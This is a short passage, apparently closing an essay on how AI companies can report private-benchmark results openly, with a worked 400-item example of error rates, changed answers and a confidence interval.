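- the number of domains tested, and the smallest change the test could reliably detect
- a dated explanation of any later change to a score, as GPT-6 Astra's launch page needed

A company can do all of this without publishing its private questions. For the 400-item example, it would need to report only that the 400 items covered one of 20 planned domains, that the error rate rose from 30% to 35%, that 50 items were newly wrong and 30 newly right, and that the 95% interval for the increase was 0.6 to 9.4 percentage points.
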